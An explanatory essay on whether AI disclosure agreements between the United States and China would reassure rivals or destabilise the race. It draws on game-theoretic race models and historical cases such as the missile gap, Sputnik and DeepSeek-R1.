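# Disclosure agreements in a race to advanced AI: when they reassure rivals and when they destabilise

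## What states would disclose about AI, and what could go wrong

In a disclosure agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states agree to tell each other specified facts about their AI programmes, such as how much computing power they have, which models they are training, what those models can do, or what has gone wrong with them. Most proposals concern the United States and China, which dominate the development of AI and compete over it openly. If such an agreement worked and each country learned exactly how far the other had got, they might either slow down or speed up.

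Disclosure could plausibly reassure rivals or destabilise the race. American officials who believed that China was two months behind, and then learned that it was a year behind, could let their companies spend longer on testing. If they learned instead that the gap was two weeks, they might press those companies to skip tests. Chinese officials would see the same figures, and a government that finds itself a year behind may decide to spend more or consider sabotage.

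The two governments have so far agreed on very little of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Washington and Beijing also plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). None of these steps would give either side a count of the other's chips or a measure of its best models.

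### Inputs, capability levels, techniques and dangers

"Openness" about AI covers several practices with different effects. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) examined openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, mostly for companies and laboratories. Four categories are enough for an agreement between states.

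Inputs are the physical, countable part of an AI programme: chips, data centres, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inputs are hard to hide. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants the United States and China to begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are.

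A count of inputs is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 after two years at the low rate, but only about 3 × 10^22 at the high rate. Two states could therefore declare the same amount of training compute and have models with very different capabilities.

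Capability levels are what a state's models can do, including unreleased ones. Barnett's proposal covers these too, through regular updates on "internal AI capabilities". Events in the spring of 2026 gave some idea of how governments react to such news. Anthropic, an American AI company, had built a model called Mythos and withheld it from general release because of its ability to break into computer systems. Alarm in Washington and Beijing led officials to explore reviving their talks on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Beijing could react to Mythos's capabilities without knowing how to build the model.

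Techniques are the algorithms, source code and training methods used to build a model. Knowing them is different from knowing how capable a rival's model is. A government that learns that its rival's model can find flaws in banking software learns where it stands in the race, but is no closer to its rival than before. If it obtains the rival's algorithms, the gap shrinks. Bostrom explains that once every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier and the end of the race becomes tighter.

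A state can therefore reveal that it has an AI programme, and even how well the programme is going, while keeping its designs secret. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, hid both its existence and its bomb designs. But even limited disclosure can help rivals. Engineers who learn that a rival has achieved something know that the search for a way to do it is worth funding, and a detailed account of a model's strengths may give clues about how it was trained.

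The last category is dangers, meaning accidents and safety findings, and it seems the easiest to disclose. Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it did not lead to openness of other kinds. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

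With AI, safety information is harder to separate from information that could help a rival. One standard safety method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The same training makes the model perform better, so a state that shares an advance in the method may also be sharing capability. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon involve information that no government wants to hand over. Bucknall and colleagues list both problems. Even discussing dangers can reveal how advanced a state's AI is. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials who favour the renewed safety talks recommend them partly because Washington would gain insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably expect to learn similar things about Washington.

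### Disclosure, verification and limits

Telling a rival something, proving it, and promising to stop are separate acts, and a treaty could contain any of them without the others.

Verification means checking that what a state has declared is true and complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that the other is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations. It assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to defeat them. A disclosure agreement can omit verification, as when one government telephones another, but then the government receiving the call has to wonder about the motive for it. A state that is ahead might understate its progress to avoid provoking anyone, while a state that is behind might exaggerate in the hope that its rival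 will treat it with more respect. Verification can expose such bluffs, but inspectors who can confirm a declaration will usually see other things too.

Limits restrict what a state may do. Barnett describes a strict version that governments might one day want. States would prohibit any training run above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would let developers get around the threshold. Such a regime needs verification. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust that others are doing the same, because a state that holds back alone may give its rival the advantage.

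Neither government has shown much interest in limiting AI development. Jake Sullivan, national security advisor under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". When the two sides met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глального регулювання ШІ*. An agreement to share information without limiting development at least avoids that objection. It may not avoid the suspicion of a trap, because Barnett recommends sharing information partly as groundwork for verified limits later.

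### What "destabilise" can mean

The leader is the state ahead in the race, and the laggard is the state behind it. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The larger a developer's lead, the more care it can take without losing the race. Bostrom gives the example of a developer whose AI works but needs six more months of work to make it controllable. With a nine-month lead, the developer can do that work and still finish first, but with a two-month lead it has to choose between finishing the safety work and finishing first. The same trade-off arises when safety reduces performance instead of taking time. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with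 a comfortable lead can run the safe version without falling behind. A government's choice depends on the lead it thinks it has, and a disclosure agreement changes that estimate.

So disclosure can destabilise a race by leading a state to cut back on safety to win. If the result is a system that its makers cannot control, the harm can fall on everyone, including the winner.

A state might also respond by spending more and building faster. It can buy more chips, build more data centres and recruit more researchers without skipping any tests, so this effect is separate from cutting safety, though the two will often occur together. Besides costing money, faster development leaves less time for safety research and for institutions to adapt, a concern Bostrom raises about anything that speeds up AI.

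The most serious possibility is a preventive attack, in which a state uses sabotage or military force to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) traces the motive to a feedback loop in which a state with an initial lead in AI uses its systems to develop better ones faster. The balance of power could then shift before other states had time to respond. States that fear such a loop have reason to attack whoever seems about to start it, and also to take risks in rushing to start their own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the leader, in this case the United States, might reassure adversaries whom its AI would otherwise allow it to overpower. One aim is to avoid preventive war.

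A single disclosure can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another, but people who call disclosure stabilising or destabilising often consider only one. Suppose both states reveal their capabilities and turn out to be almost level. Neither has much reason to fear that the other is about to pull away, so the motive for an attack weakens, but neither can spare six months for safety work. If the disclosures instead show a wide gap, the leader can spare the six months, but the laggard has a reason to build faster or to attack.

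Disclosing inputs can also both reassure rivals and create risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an openly run AI project led by the United States and its allies could reassure adversaries that it had no secret clusters or training runs. A list of data centres would serve that purpose well, but it would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

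### Daley's hypothetical agreement

In *Proving the Negative*, published in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* in August 2026, Mark Daley, chief AI officer and a professor at Western University in Canada, sets out a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China (Daley, 2026). Its central rule is that each side must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a threshold amount of computation on chips covered by the agreement, and must let the run be monitored. Daley does not specify the threshold.

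Suppose that an American laboratory plans a run above the threshold, and the American side declares it before it starts. National law requires the laboratory, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests that something is missing, the secretariat can ask for managed access, meaning an inspection under agreed restrictions. The governments will already have agreed what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Daley's suggested consequences include closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access.

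The secretariat needs to discover hidden training runs quickly. If it discovers one only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the regime has supplied what Daley calls "information, not a warning".

Daley's agreement prohibits only training runs that a party fails to declare or to open to monitoring. A state that declares its run may train a model of any size. The agreement requires states to give notice of runs above a threshold, whereas Barnett's regime would use the same kind of threshold as a ceiling. Daley calls his agreement reciprocal warning and regards it as weaker than a cap on capability but still useful, because it reduces the harm from surprise while both sides continue developing AI.

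The declarations deliberately cover only inputs. Beijing would learn from the American declaration that a large training run was coming, but not what the finished model would be able to do, how the laboratory was training it, or whether anything had gone wrong. It would also learn nothing about gains that need no new training run, such as those from letting an existing model work longer on each problem. Daley accepts this, and describes the threshold as "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". A practical reason for declaring inputs is that a large training run needs chips and electricity that outsiders have some chance of seeing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that testing a model's capabilities in a way that a determined state could not fool remains an open problem.

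The example has only two parties, but a real regime would also need the cooperation of other states that host relevant chips and cloud services. Daley also assumes, without trying to prove it, that both governments want to reduce strategic surprise. He writes that whether disclosure reassures or destabilises can depend on how decisive the two states expect the race to be, that is, how surely a small lead in performance would win it.

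## The case that disclosure reassures

People who expect disclosure to calm a race usually argue that secrecy leads governments to plan for the worst. A government that cannot see how far its rival has got still has to decide how much to spend and how fast to go, and the cautious choice is to assume the rival is close or ahead. If the rival is in fact far behind, the government takes unnecessary risks to beat it.

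### The German bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe how that fear affected safety. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay while the team did more calculations and tests. The team showed that such a reaction was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The government put development first partly because it did not know how much progress the Germans had made.

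Germany never produced an atomic bomb. In 1947, *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

The episode is weak evidence for disclosure agreements, though it is a good example of a race against a phantom. Countries at war do not exchange progress reports, and American officials would have had no reason to believe a German statement that there was no bomb. The truth might not have stopped the project by September 1944 anyway. That month Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use a finished bomb against Japan (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944), so the project already had a purpose that did not depend on Germany. Better information would have mattered more at the start, or when Teller asked for more time.

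### Ambiguity about who has advanced AI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps expects AI to produce more of this guesswork than nuclear weapons did. Missiles can be seen and counted, whereas progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Her essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many domains. She thinks the years before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who has which capabilities, are more dangerous than its arrival.

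Her reasoning comes from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes it is offensive and builds up its own. The rival sees this and does the same. Eventually one of them may conclude that striking now is better than facing a stronger enemy later.

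In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect stability even when those beliefs are wrong. A government might attack because it feared that AI would soon enable a rival to destroy its nuclear forces, even if no AI could do that. Evidence of what the rival's system could do might prevent such an attack, but a count of the rival's chips probably would not, because the government fears what the finished system can do.

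Kreps proposes shortening the ambiguous period through enough transparency for governments and leading companies to follow each other's progress. This would include published test results, disclosures about models and signs of how much compute a developer is using, but she does not ask for inspections or open source code. Rivals would learn about inputs and capability levels while techniques stayed secret.

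But Kreps assumes this transparency for the sake of argument. She admits that a state which opens up while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy for its advantages. Without transparency, going faster would leave governments less time to correct their mistakes about each other. One can therefore accept her point about ambiguity and still reject the advice to speed up, as Miles Brundage does in his chapter, which treats the pace of competition as a danger in itself.

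### Fearon on private information

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* how wrong guesses about a rival can also start wars, even when both governments are rational.

Fearon begins with the fact that war is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, in which case each pays $20 and has a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each state, the $50 it can expect to win minus the $20 it pays. Both do better under any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $60 to $40.

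More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If neither state likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This bargaining range always exists because both costs are above zero.

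But the two states have to agree roughly on *p*. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. A deal is still possible if they disagree less. If each puts its own chances at 60 per cent, each wants at least $40, and an even split satisfies both. At 70 per cent each wants at least $50, so only an even split works, and they can't reach a deal if both are more confident than that.

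Fearon then asks how two rational governments could disagree this much. He argues that they must have different information, because rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Each state knows things about its own forces, plans and willingness to fight that the other does not. But both states would gain by pooling this information and finding a settlement, so Fearon concludes that the cause of war "cannot be simply lack of information" and that something must also stop the states from sharing it.

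The desire for good terms stops them, even though each state also wants to avoid war. A weak state that passes for a strong one gets a bigger share, so it has a reason to exaggerate. A strong state may hide its strength if revealing it would spoil a surprise attack. Each side knows the other has these motives, so it discounts what it hears. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be ready to fight, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it.

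Fearon's example is July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans against Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it sounded exactly like the bluster Jagow had predicted.

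Governments can make themselves more believable by doing something a bluffing state would not risk, such as mobilising troops, but this can cause the war they want to avoid. Verified disclosure might be a safer way to be believed, because Washington could check what Beijing said about its training runs. An unverified declaration may be no more believable than the Russian warning was.

Fearon's model does not fit an AI race perfectly. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that such a race can sensibly be treated as bargaining over shares, because the winner might gain a very large and sudden advantage. Disclosure would also reduce only the danger that comes from a lack of information. It would not remove the other main cause of war in Fearon's account, which is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain, for instance when power is about to shift between them. The essay *Will competition over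 advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to AI and rates the second as the larger contributor to the risk of war.

### What advance notice is worth

Reciprocal warning appeals mainly because two states may want to avoid unpleasant surprises even if they never settle any of their disputes. Under Daley's hypothetical agreement, each side would declare large training runs before starting them.

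Suppose American satellites find a big new data centre in China. Without a disclosure agreement, officials in Washington cannot tell whether it is serving ordinary customers or training a model larger than any American one. They might decide that the only safe response is an emergency programme of their own. But if China has promised to declare any training run above the agreement's threshold, and the Americans trust the monitoring, they can infer from China's silence that no such run is under way.

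When a declaration does arrive, the other side has until the training run ends to prepare. It can strengthen its computer defences, start its own training run or ask for talks. These steps make the surprise less damaging, though they don't stop the rival's model.

Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and mobilising in an emergency would cost more than concealment is worth. The third condition depends on the second, because a government that believed six months of secrecy would win it the race would be unlikely to give up that secrecy to avoid the expense of a few emergency programmes.

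### Bohr's proposals

The physicist Niels Bohr made a far more ambitious case for openness during the Second World War. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he joined the British team working on the bomb. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, that the bomb existed before they used it.

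Bohr gave Roosevelt his reasons in a memorandum of July 1944, which he later made public in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). Without an agreement on control, he wrote, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He thought the advantage would be temporary because the atomic bomb project had turned out to be smaller than expected, and the work kept revealing easier ways to produce fissile material. In March 1945 he added that any great industrial nation might soon be able to do the same.

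Bohr thought that to prevent a secret competition, states would have to reveal their industrial efforts and military preparations, and that this was hardly conceivable unless they got a guarantee of common security in return. The first approach could be much more modest and give away no bomb designs. Governments needed only to ask one another what they would do if the physics, which everyone knew in outline, led to something that called for exceptional action. But Bohr wanted the approach to come early, because an offer made after other countries had begun to prepare might look like coercion.

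Churchill saw Bohr in May 1944, while preparing for D-Day, and seems hardly to have let him explain. Roosevelt was much warmer in August. But within a month, Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected the idea of informing the world and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Aaserud reports that they were concerned he might leak information to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his scientific adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

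In a 1948 memorandum to the US Secretary of State, Bohr proposed that the government offer immediate openness on a mutual basis, including access to information "of any kind desired". He had earlier treated openness as part of an arrangement for controlling atomic energy, but with negotiations at the United Nations stuck, he now thought it had to come first. He also expected the offer to do some good even if the other side refused it, because a refusal would look like an admission of weakness. In an open letter in 1950, he made the proposal public and called for an "open world".

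Bohr argued for this without being optimistic about the Soviet Union. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr was certain the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and foresaw an enormous arms race. Bohr was also right that the American monopoly would be short, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Nobody tried telling Stalin in 1944, so it is impossible to say whether doing so would have prevented the arms race.

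Bohr's case for openness came closer to being tested forty years later, when the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped to open his country's nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Frank von Hippel credits this openness with helping to end the nuclear arms race. This gives Bohr's case some support, but Velikhov was advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted to end the race, so it is hard to tell how much the openness itself contributed.

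### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s is a better test, because the United States had to decide what to build after learning that its frightening estimate of Soviet missiles was too high.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a few weeks later launched Sputnik. American analysts concluded that the missile programme had an extremely high priority, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting about his missiles. According to a history released by the Defense Department, the official estimate in 1959 was that the Soviets would have 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later.

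Some officials soon had reason to doubt these figures. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence officers reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was Tyuratam, the test range. But failing to find other sites did not prove that there were none. According to a paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the Americans did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had, and the Soviets were doing everything they could to withhold that number.

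The historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, credits satellites with much of the improvement. The first successful American spy satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the range of uncertainty, and a mission in late 1961 proved that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not full of ICBMs. An estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records found that many suspected areas had no missile complexes as of the summer of 1961, but two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places that analysts had not suspected. Overall, though, the perceived threat shrank enormously, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the total deployment of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, at four launchers.

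So the United States had been competing with a largely imaginary force. A study by the CIA (1975) traces the whole dispute to "an information gap of major proportions" and explains that agents, intercepted communications and photographs closed it. The Soviet Union disclosed nothing voluntarily. Like Fearon's weak state, it had good reason to let its rival overestimate it. The states whose disclosures would reassure rivals most may often be the ones with the most to gain from bluffing.

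Even after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 ICBMs, which is a problem for the case that disclosure reassures.

One plausible reason is that the new intelligence described the present, while American planners had to prepare for several years ahead. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) described tests of new Soviet missiles, one of them probably a second-generation ICBM. Six of the last seven tests had generally succeeded. The estimate in the later State Department document was that the Soviet Union would have 205 to 235 operational ICBM launchers by mid-1964 and 250 to 350 by mid-1965. Planners who learned that the Soviets had very few missiles thus had reason to expect many more. This can't be the whole explanation, because 1,000 is nearly three times the highest of those figures. Worries about later years, or motives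 unrelated to Soviet numbers, must account for the rest.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty. If China showed that its best model was a year behind, American officials would still want to know about the data centres it was building. Daley's advance declarations would help more than a count of existing chips, but they cover only the next training run.

Better information did not prevent a crisis either. Kreps lists Cuba among the crises that uncertainty caused between 1945 and 1962, but the Cuban missile crisis began about a year after the United States learned there was no missile gap. She could fairly reply that the Americans had learned about Soviet missiles but still knew little about Soviet intentions. Agreements that cover only chips and training runs would also reveal little about a rival's intentions.

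### When the truth is worse than the guess

The German bomb and the missile gap appeal to supporters of disclosure as examples because in both cases the rival was weaker than people feared. The main weakness of their argument is that it assumes rivals are generally weaker than feared, when governments can just as easily underestimate them.

Russia underestimated Japan before their war in 1904. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia, and it knew how much its own army had improved. The truth would have alarmed the Russians, but it might also have prevented the war by persuading them to offer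 more.

Alarming news can help keep the peace when the alarmed side can respond by making concessions. In an AI race, that side can instead skip tests and go faster, and nothing obliges it to offer its rival better terms.

Some supporters of transparency would therefore prefer to leave certain things uncertain. In AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning an AI race today, and that this gives rivals a reason to cooperate. If a winner became clear, the losing side might turn to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. So he is less hopeful than Kreps that rivals will be calmer once they can see each other's progress, but he still wants states to verify particular capabilities and constraints, with the sensitive details hidden.

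## The case that disclosure makes the race more dangerous

Critics of disclosure worry that two states will cut back on safety to get ahead if they learn they are almost level. They also worry that proof of an achievement will bring more competitors into the race, and that the laggard will learn from a disclosure how to catch up.

### Rivals who learn that they are level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI either works or causes a disaster, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it works. A winner with a safety level of 0.5 therefore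 has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Enmity, meaning how much a team loses if a rival wins safely, also varies between races. At the model's maximum, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it will take almost any risk to avoid losing.

Suppose two such bitter rivals each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. One is at 3.6 and the other at 3.5. If each knows only its own figure, each expects that it will probably win without taking risks, because its figure is high. Both therefore take full precautions, and nothing goes wrong.

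If nothing changes except that the teams can see each other's figures, the laggard realises that it can win by dropping slightly more than a tenth of its precautions. The leader responds by dropping some of its own, and they go on undercutting each other until the laggard has no precautions left to drop. The leader can then keep only a tenth of the maximum level of safety, which is the most its lead allows, and the race ends with a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

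Disclosure sometimes makes the race safer. If the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, then without disclosure the stronger team knows only that its own capability is mediocre, so it gives up a quarter of its precautions to be competitive. Once it learns that it is more than a point ahead, it can keep all of them and still be competitive.

Disclosure does bitter rivals more harm than good. Over all the possible pairs of teams in this example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at about 8 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and about 23 per cent when each also knows the other's. If capabilities are secret, the race can go wrong only when both teams are in the weaker half of the range, which happens 25 per cent of the time, because strong teams feel safe enough to be careful. If capabilities are disclosed, the race can go wrong whenever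 the teams are within a point of each other, however strong they are, and that happens about 44 per cent of the time.

In the model, the race is safest when teams do not know even their own capability. That was a reasonable assumption in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be. It is less useful as advice to governments that can test their own AI systems. An open race can also be safer than a secret one when enmity is low and cutting safety gains a team a lot relative to skill, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing more information in those conditions.

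This argument depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, even a lead of a tenth of a point is decisive, so one more small cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because it requires states to understand the research process perfectly. Real laboratories get lucky, or spend a year on an approach that doesn't work. A laggard that might win anyway has less reason to give up all its precautions for a slightly better chance.

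### Sputnik

Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless think close rivals can behave this way, and cite the space race as their example. Before October 1957, the American and Soviet governments each knew the other had a satellite programme. But the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority.

Sputnik's launch surprised American policymakers. Eisenhower again prioritised Vanguard, a satellite project that had fallen behind schedule. An American attempt failed in December 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958, four months after Sputnik. Competition in space continued long afterwards. Between 1964 and 1966, the United States spent more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA.

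Sputnik is good evidence that a demonstration can make a close rival go faster, but the evidence that it made the rival careless is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. The accident they mention, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

The United States was already trying to launch a satellite, so Sputnik sped up an existing competitor. A demonstration can also attract states that were not competing, by showing that the effort could be worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as a reason for states to hide their capabilities. More competitors could make an open race much more dangerous. In the earlier example from *Racing to the Precipice*, where bitter rivals can all see one another's capabilities, going from two rivals to five raises the chance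 of disaster from about 23 to about 45 per cent. With five teams, the best two are more likely to be close in capability.

### South Africa's hidden weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues present South Africa as the contrasting case, in which secrecy prevented a race. They describe a government that cared more about hiding its nuclear programme than about finishing quickly, and write that it assembled its first "thermonuclear weapon" in 1979 and five more by 1990. They argue that rivals did not race to catch up because they did not know how far behind they were.

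According to Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, all of South Africa's completed nuclear weapons were simple gun-type fission bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. South Africa expected each to yield 14 to 19 kilotons. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the designs for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1993, after South Africa had dismantled the weapons and admitted to having built them. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) records that the country also studied thermonuclear technology, which uses a fission explosion to set off a far more powerful fusion reaction, but that its government limited the programme to fission devices.

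Even the fission programme went badly. The 1979 device could be used only for an underground demonstration. Engineers then found a serious safety defect in the military design, and Kelley reports that most of the usable weapons were not ready until 1988 or 1989. Other countries therefore had very little to race against for most of the programme's life.

They also knew some of what South Africa was hiding. In July 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Under international pressure, South Africa covered the test shafts with concrete and left the site. Eight months later, American intelligence agencies admitted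 in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were still unsure about the country's plans. But by the 1980s most analysts assumed that South Africa had a weapons programme.

So other governments found the test site, suspected the rest, and still did not start a race.

South Africa's secrecy probably mattered less than its lack of rivals to race against. Its enemies in the region had no prospect of building a bomb, and the superpowers, which had thousands of warheads each, did not need more to counter South Africa's six crude ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues class this as a race with a small gap, but South Africa was never close to the leaders.

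One bad effect of discovery was that the South African government, embarrassed by the lapse, moved the weapons work from its civilian scientists to a state arms manufacturer with stricter security. A state that expects exposure to bring pressure may respond by hiding its programme better.

### Disclosures that teach the laggard

Disclosure can also close the gap between rivals by revealing techniques. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. A disclosure agreement could unintentionally leak some designs too.

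*Racing to the Precipice* treats each team's capability as fixed, so it leaves out the danger that a leak helps a rival catch up. Its logic still shows why a leak could matter. If a bitter rival moves from 3.0 to 3.5 while the leader stays at 3.6, the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. The leader can then maintain only a tenth of full safety without falling behind, instead of six tenths, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 90 per cent.

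The inspections in South Africa illustrate how hard it is to let people check a programme without teaching them anything. The IAEA let Kelley handle the design details because he already had an American nuclear weapons clearance. He recalls that some people from states without nuclear weapons still tried aggressively to get design information, even though the visit was friendly and the programme no longer existed.

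Spying on a rival's progress raises the same problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's AI programme and stealing its secrets. An agent who can see how advanced a laboratory's work is can probably also see the methods it used.

### DeepSeek-R1

The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 showed that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, could build a model that was good at reasoning through problems, apparently at a much lower cost than its American competitors. DeepSeek also published an account of how it built the model.

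The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training step by step. The developers started by training the model on thousands of examples of human-like reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Next they trained it on its better answers and other material, before a final round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

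An earlier version, R1-Zero, was perhaps more instructive for other developers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, explains that R1-Zero's rewards came from simple rules, such as whether an answer was correct or a program ran. DeepSeek had shown that a model could learn to reason without human-written reasoning to copy.

Any laboratory could use this, including the American ones that most people thought were ahead, so R1 is not a clear case of a leader helping a laggard. Some in Washington suspected that DeepSeek had already obtained techniques from American laboratories. Reuters' *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security* reported that Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency thought intellectual property theft might have played a part.

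DeepSeek's advances wiped more than $1 trillion off American stocks, Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune*, and Trump called them a wake-up call for American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win". Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reported that the models had shaken the consensus that the United States had a strong lead. Americans learned that the gap was smaller than they had thought, and their president told them to compete harder, which is roughly what critics of disclosure would predict.

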